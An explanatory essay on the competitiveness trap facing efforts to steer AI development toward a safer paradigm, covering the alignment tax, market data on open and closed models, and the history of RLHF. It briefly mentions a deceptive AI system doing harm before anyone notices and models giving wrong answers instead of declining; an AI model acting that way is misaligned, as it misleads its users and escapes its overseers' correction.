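# The competitiveness trap in promoting a safer AI paradigm

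## The argument and the terms it needs

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are built in the same basic way. A developer trains a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, on a vast body of writing. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to turn the model into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. A paradigm is a basic way of building and training AI, such as this one. Some researchers doubt that anyone can make the prevailing paradigm reliably safe, because its systems' goals and reasoning emerge from training and nobody writes them by hand. They would like developers to move to a paradigm whose systems people could understand or control more easily. Steering means deliberately trying to bring about such a move, as opposed to making the prevailing paradigm safer.

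The competitiveness trap is an objection to steering. A safer kind of AI protects nobody if developers don't use it, and they probably won't if it is much less capable or much more expensive than its rivals. So its advocates have to make it competitive, which means working at the frontier, the level of the most capable systems at the time. But many of them wanted a safer paradigm because they thought the frontier was already moving too fast.

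### The premises

The argument has five steps. It depends on the tolerated margin, which is the largest disadvantage in capability or cost at which buyers or developers would still choose the safer system.

1. Developers and buyers choose between AI systems mainly on capability and cost.
2. They ignore a safer paradigm that falls short of its rivals by more than the tolerated margin.
3. A new paradigm starts outside that margin, and only frontier research closes the gap.
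4. Frontier research spreads to rivals, or spurs them to move faster.
5. Successful steering therefore requires the harm that it was meant to prevent.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims and could each turn out false. Step 5 is the conclusion.

Buyers might care about more than capability and cost. A hospital or a bank may pay extra for a system whose errors it can predict, and a law can ban the less safe product. For whole societies, Assadi names three conditions in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that could in principle stop competition from deciding outcomes: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If none of these holds, Assadi finds it hard to see how people avoid a future that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper gives the rise of agriculture as one example of a change that came about this way.

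The narrower the tolerated margin, the harder the trap is to escape. If buyers accept a 30% disadvantage, a safer paradigm can trail the frontier by some distance and still win customers, but if they accept only 2%, it has to nearly match the frontier. A serious accident with the prevailing kind of system could widen the margin within days.

Closing the gap may not take new frontier research, either. To match its rivals, a newcomer has to reach the frontier, not push it forward, and it may be able to do that by reusing published methods. But its rivals keep advancing in the meantime.

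A developer's findings may not help its rivals, because the developer can keep them secret and some are useless outside the paradigm that produced them. Rivals that are already moving as fast as their money and chips allow may also be unable to speed up.

These last two escapes are in tension. A small modification of existing language models starts close to the frontier and needs little research to become competitive, but whatever its developers learn carries over to ordinary language models almost at once. With a paradigm built on a new theory, much less carries over, but it starts much further back. Advocates of steering can choose where on this range to work, but reducing one problem usually makes the other worse.

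Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion in step 5 does not follow from them. They imply that steering does some harm of the kind its advocates feared, but not that this harm outweighs the benefit, which depends on how large each is.

### The alignment tax

The disadvantage of a safer system is usually called the alignment tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developer intends. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is as competent as possible. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, covers extra developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as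 financial cost.

The same entry describes two extremes. At "No Tax", alignment sacrifices nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only options are an unaligned system or no benefit from AI. The entry puts the likely tax between these extremes. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for a tax below zero, where alignment makes the product better. A tax can also change as systems improve. A safety method may reduce performance by a few per cent today and later reach a ceiling beyond which no amount of extra time, money or computation lets the safe system match the unsafe one.

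Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI built from GPT-3, this tax was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before a model's release. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, which OpenAI later cut to about three by reusing code and data.

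Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax as a monetary cost by measuring how much more computation the aligned model needs, when it runs, to regain the lost performance. A model that has to write two answers every time and keep the better one uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. The evidence offered for this is thin. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions, and two less restricted rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. Leike noted that the products differed in several other ways, so the restrictions may not be the reason.

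The tolerable tax can be very large when an AI system does not compete in a market. Leike's example is a developer that uses AI to do alignment research for its own next model. If the research would take computation worth 1% of the cost of developing that model, a 1,000% tax would raise the total to only 11%. Leike thought that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for this kind of work. Premise 1 plainly fails here because the developer is choosing a tool for its own use, and no customer is comparing that tool with a rival's. A safer paradigm could find its first users among such developers, although using it for internal research would displace very little other AI.

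Christiano distinguished between getting people to pay the tax and reducing it until developers will pay it unprompted. The entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, divides the first response into persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups to coordinate so that all of them pay together. Reducing the tax can mean making existing algorithms easier to align, or advancing those that are already easy to align, ahead of the rest.

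Steering is the last of these, and Christiano illustrated it in the 2019 talk with two kinds of AI. One draws inferences from models of the world that people can read, and acts on beliefs they can inspect. The other is a black box that a developer obtains by optimization. Someone who thinks the readable kind is easier to align can lower the tax by advancing it. Christiano described this as a fairly common view among academics and roughly the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked on the theory of alignment for many years.

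This route requires making the readable AI more capable, and the trap is an objection to doing that. Getting people to pay the tax avoids the objection, since persuasion and treaties don't advance anyone's technology, but it faces the problem of competition directly. The two responses also help each other, because it is easier to persuade people to pay a smaller tax. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a related point in a comment on *AI alignment landscape*, the post that accompanied the talk (Christiano, 2019). He wrote that better coordination among developers often helps them both to pay technical taxes and to handle the effects of AI once it is in use.

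### Three meanings of "competitive"

People who argue about whether a safer system can compete often mean different things by "compete". Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three meanings in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can create it as early as its rivals or not much later.

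Which of the three decides the outcome depends on how AI develops, and Kokotajlo sketched scenarios to show this. In one, a system inside a single laboratory starts improving itself very rapidly, and its owner gains a decisive lead. The date then settles nearly everything. A project loses if it finishes 100 days after its rival, even if its system is twice as capable and costs half as much. In another, AI agents take over the world economy across several decades while power stays dispersed. A late start then hardly matters, and the best combination of performance and cost prevails. In a third, powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade, and the best strategic advice prevails almost regardless of cost.

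In the discussion under *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Christiano observed that developers can usually trade performance against cost, and he preferred to use a single number, calling a system "competitive with X% overhead". He aimed for about 10% overhead in his own alignment scheme, which trains AI systems to imitate humans and then amplifies them, but said the best version then available was neither competitive nor aligned in a way that would scale. Kokotajlo answered that the exchange rate between performance and price varies too much for one number. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the slow economic scenario, and to a hundredth among the scheming factions.

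A single overhead figure works well enough for safety measures that a developer adds to an existing system, where the gap is small, but it works badly for a new paradigm. Christiano himself warned that very large gaps are hard to measure this way, since nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean to sensibly spend a thousand times more on an old technology. The biggest problem for a new paradigm is usually timing, because it could be better and cheaper in the long run and still arrive too late to compete.

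### The exchange of 2025

The dispute over steering appeared in brief on LessWrong in 2025. After listening to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, listed what now seemed most urgent. The first item was to develop safer AI technology that the leading laboratories could switch to. A laboratory with no alternative has to give up a great deal to take signs of misalignment seriously, because its only response is to stop. It would give up less if it had a substitute.

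Demski listed routes ranging from small changes to present systems, to scaling up infra-Bayesianism (an extension of probability theory for agents whose uncertainty no single set of probabilities can describe), to building a new theory from scratch. The practical method was to answer published demonstrations of unsafe behaviour with a counter-demonstration that does better on several of the same measures without gaming them. The second item was to make AI less of an agent. Developers would stop rewarding models directly over long chains of activity and would build tools that extend a person's thinking, something like a very powerful autocomplete.

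Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, was sceptical of any plan to steer away from AI agents and the present generative paradigm. "Seems really hard to make this competitive enough", he wrote, and he had other hopes that looked more achievable. He doubted whether anyone could deliberately push the eventual paradigm towards something quite different and safer, but he did not predict that powerful AI would come from a simple extension of current methods.

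Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel agreed and generalised the argument. He described technologies that harm the public but benefit each person who uses them. People could reduce the harm, add safeguards, or ban or regulate the technology. Advocates of steering instead propose developing a fundamentally different technology that fills the same role without the harm but is slightly less competitive. Gietelink Oldenziel suspected that advocates overestimate how much anyone can influence the course of technology, that people like such plans because they sound good, and that the plans can do net harm by drawing effort away from duller remedies. He excluded cases in which the safer technology wins because it is cheaper. Plastic billiard balls spared elephants, and he remembered concern for elephants as part of the reason for inventing them, but they replaced ivory because they were far cheaper. He asked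 for a historical example of people purposely and successfully moving to a technology that was safer but significantly less competitive.

Several people replied that history has many such examples. Governments make almost every product meet safety standards, which often make it more expensive or less effective than it could be. One commenter concluded that the useful question is whether governments would accept that trade-off for AI. To accept it, they would have to believe that AI is dangerous, believe that the substitute would reduce the danger, and have the substitute in time. Another commenter pointed to explosives. Early industrial chemists had only one or two kinds to choose from, and armies put up with unstable ones. The choice became easy once chemists developed explosives that were both stable and effective. The same commenter conceded that if the first kind of AI goes badly wrong,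 there might be no second attempt.

Gietelink Oldenziel then narrowed the request to a replacement that uses a different design principle, that people develop deliberately because of a public harm, and that can take over despite being slightly less competitive. The participants argued about whether solar power qualifies.

The reply about regulation refutes the broad claim that people never accept a safer and less competitive product. It gives less support to steering as a separate strategy, because in most of those cases the law displaced the more dangerous product, and Gietelink Oldenziel had already listed law as an alternative. It does suggest that a government will more readily ban something when a tolerable replacement exists. Demski's proposal is strongest on this reading, as a bet that people will accept a larger competitive disadvantage after some alarming event, and that the world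 will be better off if a safer system is ready by then. The proposal then doesn't depend on the safer system winning in open competition in ordinary times. One commenter made the same bet from an investor's perspective, expecting that the dangerous kind of AI might later suffer from regulation or from being hard to oversee, and that firms with an alternative could then profit.

It is unclear whether any alternative could be ready in time. One participant saw at least an 80% chance that language models, with additions, would lead to AI with general human-level ability within about five years. Starting afresh would then be nearly impossible unless something slowed the existing paradigm first. Another expected that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models in the near term would be a change to how developers fine-tune those models. Such a version would be more likely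 to be ready in time, but it would lose much of the mathematics and most of its difference from the existing paradigm. A more hopeful contributor argued that even an unfinished research agenda has value, because future AI systems could complete it quickly if humans had already worked out what to ask for.

### The relative progress problem

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses premise 4, that safety-minded research ends up speeding up AI in general, more fully. The paper advises governments and foundations that want to support alignment work. Its authors argue that society should want safeguards to progress quickly relative to capabilities, but that some alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. They call this the relative progress problem. A capability externality is an advance in general capability that results from safety work,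 and they describe four ways one can arise.

Safety work can speed up AI development most directly by making systems more useful. A system that does what people want earns more, and its developer can put the revenue into the next model. Success also draws in competitors. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Better systems also help their makers with AI research. Safety research can lead to incidental discoveries too. Interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of models partly to detect deception, gave one team ideas for handling longer texts, and the team wrote that its work would not have been possible without them. Safety funding can also go to researchers who mainly want more capable AI but describe their projects as safety work to win grants. Lastly, warnings that AI could be dangerous tell people that it could be powerful. Guest and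 colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were each founded partly out of worry about large-scale risk.

Despite these effects, Guest and colleagues expect public support for alignment research to be highly beneficial if funders and researchers take precautions. Many people are already trying to make AI more capable, so an accidental contribution from safety researchers may add little, and the power of AI gets ample publicity without their warnings. Funders can favour projects that reduce risk more than they add usefulness, and can ask outside critics to challenge a proposal before funding it. If a finding could both help and harm, researchers can share it only with people who work on safeguards, though this makes it harder for others to check and build on.

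This reassurance applies less well to steering. It rests partly on the contributions to capability being accidental by-products of work with other aims. Someone who wants a safer paradigm to displace its rivals aims at capability on purpose and fails without it. The advice to favour projects that add little usefulness doesn't help them, because an alternative has to be useful to displace anything. The point about numbers still applies, because a small group working on an unfamiliar design adds little to an industry that already employs thousands of researchers, unless the design contains an idea the industry can use.

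### A numerical illustration

Steering is worthwhile when the chance of displacement times the risk it would remove is greater than the risk that faster progress adds. The figures below are invented, only to illustrate how the answer depends on these three quantities.

Suppose the prevailing paradigm carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the safer one carries 5%. Displacing the prevailing paradigm would then cut the risk by 15 percentage points. Suppose also that the research needed to make the safer paradigm competitive speeds up everyone's progress, which adds 1.5 percentage points of risk whether or not displacement follows.

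| Chance of displacement | Expected risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 1.5 | +4.5 |

The break-even chance is 10%, which is the risk added divided by the risk removed. Someone who gives the safer paradigm a 20% chance of displacing the current one should support it, and someone who gives it a 5% chance should not, even if they agree about everything else. The break-even chance depends heavily on the other assumptions. It falls to 2% if the industry would have made the same discoveries anyway and steering adds only 0.3 points of risk. It rises to 30% if the safer paradigm carries a 15% risk instead of 5%, because displacement then removes only 5 points.

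The table treats the chance of displacement and the added risk as separate quantities, but the same research raises both, though not necessarily at the same rate. Because buyers ignore a system that falls outside the tolerated margin, a programme can spend years approaching the frontier and leaking ideas while its chance of displacing anything stays near zero. Suppose a modest programme adds 0.5 points of risk and has a 1% chance of success. It loses 0.35 points on balance. A programme that adds six times as much risk, 3 points, but has a 30% chance of success gains 1.5. On these figures, the modest programme is worse than both the larger one and doing nothing, so keeping the effort small to limit the damage can produce a worse result. Formal models of races between developers can make the added risk depend on how rivals respond.

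Demski's version instead changes the modest programme's chance of success. That chance might be 8% rather than 1% if the programme has a prototype ready when an alarming failure makes laboratories willing to accept a worse product. The programme would then remove an expected 1.2 points of risk while still adding 0.5, a net reduction of 0.7 points without pushing the frontier any further.

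## How much capability buyers give up for other benefits

The market for AI models offers some evidence of how much capability buyers will give up, because they already choose between the most capable models and weaker, cheaper ones. Most of the cheaper ones are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. Buyers' choices in this market show how much capability they give up to save money or for convenience, but not how much they would give up for safety, since open-weight models belong to the same paradigm as closed ones and are no safer.

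### Open and closed models in 2025

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) matches the use of AI models with their scores on public tests. The usage data cover May to September 2025 and come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Use is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

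The open models in use scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, 83% as high on a set of coding problems, and 97% as high in a contest where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Weighted by use, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones, but they handled only 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue.

A capability deficit can't fully explain why buyers chose closed models over open ones. Nagle and Yue found that buyers often stayed with closed models that were both weaker and more expensive than an open one. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% against 67%) and on coding (52% against 46%) at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had far more use. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models had 63 to 88% less use than comparable closed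 ones. So buyers who passed up an 84% discount may not have done so to avoid losing a tenth of a model's capability. If that were their reason, the trap would be very hard to escape, since a safer paradigm may offer no discount at all.

They also simulated moving all customers of outclassed closed models to better and cheaper open ones, which cut average prices by about 70% and raised average scores by about 14%. So buyers were paying a very large premium, either for something that the tests and prices don't capture or by mistake.

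Nagle and Yue list possible reasons but could not separate their effects. Firms tune their instructions and software to one model, so switching takes work. An established supplier offers support and legal recourse. Managers trust familiar brands, and some wrongly believe that an open model will expose their data to competitors. Public tests may also miss qualities that matter at work, including safety and how often a model makes things up. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* likewise argues that many of the leading closed models' most impressive gains don't show up on public benchmarks. Some buyers probably just weren't paying attention. They could have saved some of the money by moving to newer closed models, and distrust of open models doesn't explain why they didn't.

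The success of steering therefore depends partly on who offers the safer system. If an established developer moved its products to a safer paradigm, its customers might stay out of habit and trust despite a modest loss of capability. A newcomer could offer the same system, or a better one, and still attract few of those customers.

The sample is small, since Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter carries about 1% of the market or less. Its customers also chose a service built for trying different models, so buyers elsewhere may have been even more attached to closed models. On the other hand, the records leave out firms that run open models on their own machines.

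### The reversal in 2026

The pattern did not last. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November.

The capability gap had also narrowed. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, an account of a Mozilla study, reports scores of 57 for the open model Kimi K3 and 61 for the best closed model. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks.

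In a joint investigation published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. The committees drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees think that the commonly assumed lag of about six months behind the American frontier no longer holds in cybersecurity.

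Many buyers will therefore accept a lag of some months in return for a low price and a model they can adapt. The committees think these buyers are also accepting a security risk. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley quoted, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" for a lower initial cost. The committees compare the trend to the Chinese firm Huawei's sale of network equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

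However, if open models still cost 16% as much per token as closed ones, a 69% share of tokens would bring them only about 26% of spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026 to agents, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may call a model many times to finish one task, rereading its own work, and at that volume a sixfold difference in price is hard to ignore. Buyers seem to be sending bulk work to cheap models while paying much more per token for the rest. A safer but costlier system would lose the bulk work on price and have to compete for the demanding jobs, where buyers care most about capability.

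### How demand responds to price and quality

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also used OpenRouter data and estimated that when a company that hosts a model cuts its price by 1%, its traffic rises by about 1.1% (a price elasticity of −1.11). The estimate compares companies that host the same open model at different prices. This holds the model's quality fixed, so the estimate doesn't measure how many customers would leave one model for a safer or stronger one. OpenRouter's software also causes part of the response by automatically sending some requests to cheaper hosts, without a decision by the buyer.

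The closest thing to an estimate for quality comes from list prices. Demirer and colleagues found that, across 152 models in December 2025, each additional point on the Intelligence Index was associated with a price about 4% higher. Open models cost 87% less than closed ones with equal scores. In the calculation that produced the 87% figure, each point adds about 5% to the price, so the discount is equivalent to nearly 40 points on an index where the best model then scored just over 70. Buyers are unlikely to see openness as that large a defect. Much of the discount comes from competition among sellers, since more than 20 companies may host the same open model, while the developer of a closed model sets its own price.

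Extra capability costs much more at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62 on the current index and its GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's price per token is four times Sol's, or about 32% more per point, compounded. The index has changed since 2025, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but customers who want the best model pay much more for a small gain.

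Most customers don't buy the most capable model. In December 2025 the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 44, and 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less. The models used for programming averaged 51, and those used for translation averaged 32. Much of the market already accepts a large capability deficit, so people could use a safer system for translation long before it matched the most capable models. That would remove little risk, however, if the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems.

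Steering also requires the safer system to take customers from the old ones. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks, but often don't draw those users from rival developers. Demirer and colleagues observed that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's models lost little. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to add new demand without taking much from other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* also concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another developer's models. A safer system from an outsider might therefore find a market without shrinking the prevailing paradigm. Displacement looks easier when a developer replaces its own product.

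### Whether buyers pay for reliability

Reliability is a kind of safety that benefits the buyer directly, so buyers should be more willing to pay for it than for most other kinds. Artificial Analysis tests one part of it with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. For the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

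In November 2026 Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its figures from late October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon scores 60 on the Intelligence Index, about two points below Astra and one above Opus. A buyer could therefore avoid most of the guessing by choosing Carbon, while giving up almost no general capability.

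Usage data gives little sign that buyers flocked to Claude Opus 5.5, the model that guesses less. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, it ranked fourth by tokens processed, behind three Chinese models and ahead of every other American one. This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in price, coding ability and many other ways.

The guessing rate is also easy to misread. Suppose one model knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another knows 50% and guesses on 11% of the rest. The first gets about 12% of all questions wrong and the second about 5.5%, but the second leaves 44.5% unanswered. Someone who can check the answers may sensibly prefer the first. The 80% and 50% figures are invented, but Astra ranks second on the test for the share of questions it answers correctly.

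Other evidence is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that many users pay a premium for quality, capability or stability, and that developers hesitate to build on cheap models that are not quite reliable. But people don't always pay more when the stakes are high. Demirer and colleagues found that people using models for legal work paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, while those trying to improve websites' search rankings paid $1.40.

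Buyers do complain about unreliable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative feedback on a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with and promised to prioritise it. Complaints can thus influence a developer even when customers stay. But users complain about faults they notice, so a model that behaves well in ordinary use and is dangerous only in rare circumstances would not provoke complaints.

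### A threshold from software security

Computer security has a longer record of how much performance people will give up for protection. Programs written in C and C++ often contain memory errors that let attackers take control of a machine. Researchers have invented many defences, most of which slow programs down. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer, Wei and Song, 2013) reviewed these defences and found that those adding more than roughly 10% to a program's running time rarely came into wide use. The ones that spread, such as preventing a processor from running data as if it were code, slowed programs very little. Complete memory protection could more than double running time, and hardly anyone adopted it. Defences that broke existing programs also tended not to be adopted.

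The threshold happens to match Leike's guess that a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but it is based on what people did. Later practice mostly fits it. In 2024 Google reported that adding checks against one class of memory error across its C++ services had slowed them by about 0.3% on average. Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors, is closer to a new paradigm, and its use has grown partly because its programs run about as fast as those in C++.

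The clearest exception came after researchers disclosed in January 2018 that a processor flaw called Meltdown let ordinary programs read protected memory. The makers of the main operating systems soon shipped a fix that slowed some workloads by more than 10%. Demski's version of steering involves waiting for this kind of event, although the fix patched existing systems and didn't require anyone to switch to a new design.

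### Why the margins don't convert

A safer system might score 10% lower than its rivals on a benchmark, cost 10% more, use 10% more computation or be released a month later. A buyer who tolerates one of these disadvantages may reject another.

A small deficit in benchmark scores can become a large one on long tasks because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while a model at 98% finishes about 13%. The second model is only one point worse per step, but it finishes almost two thirds fewer tasks. The same deficit hardly matters for a single question whose answer someone will check anyway.

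A compute multiple measures how much more a developer spends, which can differ widely from how much more its customers pay. Closed models sell well above the cost of running them, so a developer with a large profit margin could absorb a doubling of computation without raising its price. A company hosting an open model at close to cost could not. Proposals that state an acceptable tax as a compute multiple, as some do for keeping a model's reasoning readable, therefore don't show how much of the added cost would reach buyers. Even a noticeable price rise may be trivial compared with the salary of the person using the model.

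Delay is even harder to convert. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of capability at the level of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. At that rate the price halves roughly every ten weeks, so a system that costs twice as much to run as its rival would match the rival's current price in ten weeks. For a buyer who wants a fixed level of capability, a 100% tax therefore amounts to a ten-week delay. This conversion doesn't work for a buyer who needs the best system available, because the rival will have improved in the meantime.

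A short delay can also use up most of a product's commercial life. Nagle and Yue calculated that in the first half of 2025 the best open model took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed one on GPQA, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. The most popular model on OpenRouter typically held that position for only a few months. A developer that was always 13 weeks late might almost never have the leading product, even if every product it released was good.

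### Safety that benefits other people

Buyers of cheap models keep the money they save. Buyers of safer AI systems also get some of the benefit, because they suffer fewer errors and accidents. But advocates of steering care most about lowering the risk of catastrophe, and nearly all of that benefit goes to other people.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI. A safer system would cost it 10% more, or $100,000, and would prevent $1 million a year of expected harm. If 1% of that harm would fall on the company, switching would save it $10,000. Society as a whole would gain $900,000 from the switch, but the company would lose $90,000, so it stays with the less safe system. It would pay at most 1% more for the safer one. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the buyer bears only a small part of the harm.

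The amount of capability buyers give up for cheaper models is therefore a poor guide to how much they would give up for safer ones, and probably a large overestimate. Buyers of open-weight models also got a large discount in exchange for some capability, while buyers of safer models may have to accept less capability and pay more. Even the 10% threshold for memory protection may be too high an estimate for safer AI, since the owner of a protected computer receives much of the benefit.

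Liability, insurance and regulation can make buyers bear some of the harm that would otherwise fall on others, and so increase how much capability they will give up for safety. Procurement rules can remove the choice altogether. The House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Under such a rule, a contractor would have to use another model for that work, however much more it cost.

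## Training on human feedback, a safety method that improved the product

A safety method that also improves the product can spread without a law, a subsidy or an appeal to conscience. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Alignment researchers developed it as a first step towards controlling much more powerful systems. Every major developer adopted it or a close variant, largely because customers liked the resulting models.

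### How the training works

After its first training, a language model only continues text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, the version they had trained on human feedback, began writing the story.

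They built InstructGPT in three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

Next, the contractors compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked several answers that models had written, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. The usual formula is

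P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the better answer 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

In the last step the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so too much training against it produces answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training maximises the average of

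r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model assign to the answer. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

### From alignment research to standard practice

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a deceptive system might do harm before anyone noticed. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But most researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive for even the basic version to work.

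In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed that the basic version was affordable. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and estimated that 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. OpenAI then formed a team to apply the method to language models. The team finished its first such project in 2019, and some of its members later began putting the results into products.

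OpenAI's ChatGPT brought the method to the public in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Developers who did not share Christiano's worries had a reason to copy the method, because an assistant that does what people ask is easier to sell than a program that continues their text. Some developers replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from an AI. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, did this for harmlessness but kept human feedback for helpfulness.

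### The early measurements

Anthropic's first measurements were of a simpler method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request. Small models got worse at other tasks, presumably because they handled the long prompt poorly. Large models did about as well with it as without it, even at writing computer programs.

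Ouyang's team found a much larger gain. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often in tasks such as summarising a supplied text (21% of the time against 41%). Training the larger InstructGPT on human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.) This comparison leaves out the contractors' pay and the researchers' time.

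The contractors were judging answers to the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. They preferred the small model, which knew no more than GPT-3, because it had learned to treat a request as an instruction and GPT-3 had not. For those customers, a cheap round of alignment training helped more than making the model a hundred times larger.

Training on human feedback also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the last stage of training. The improved version beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests.

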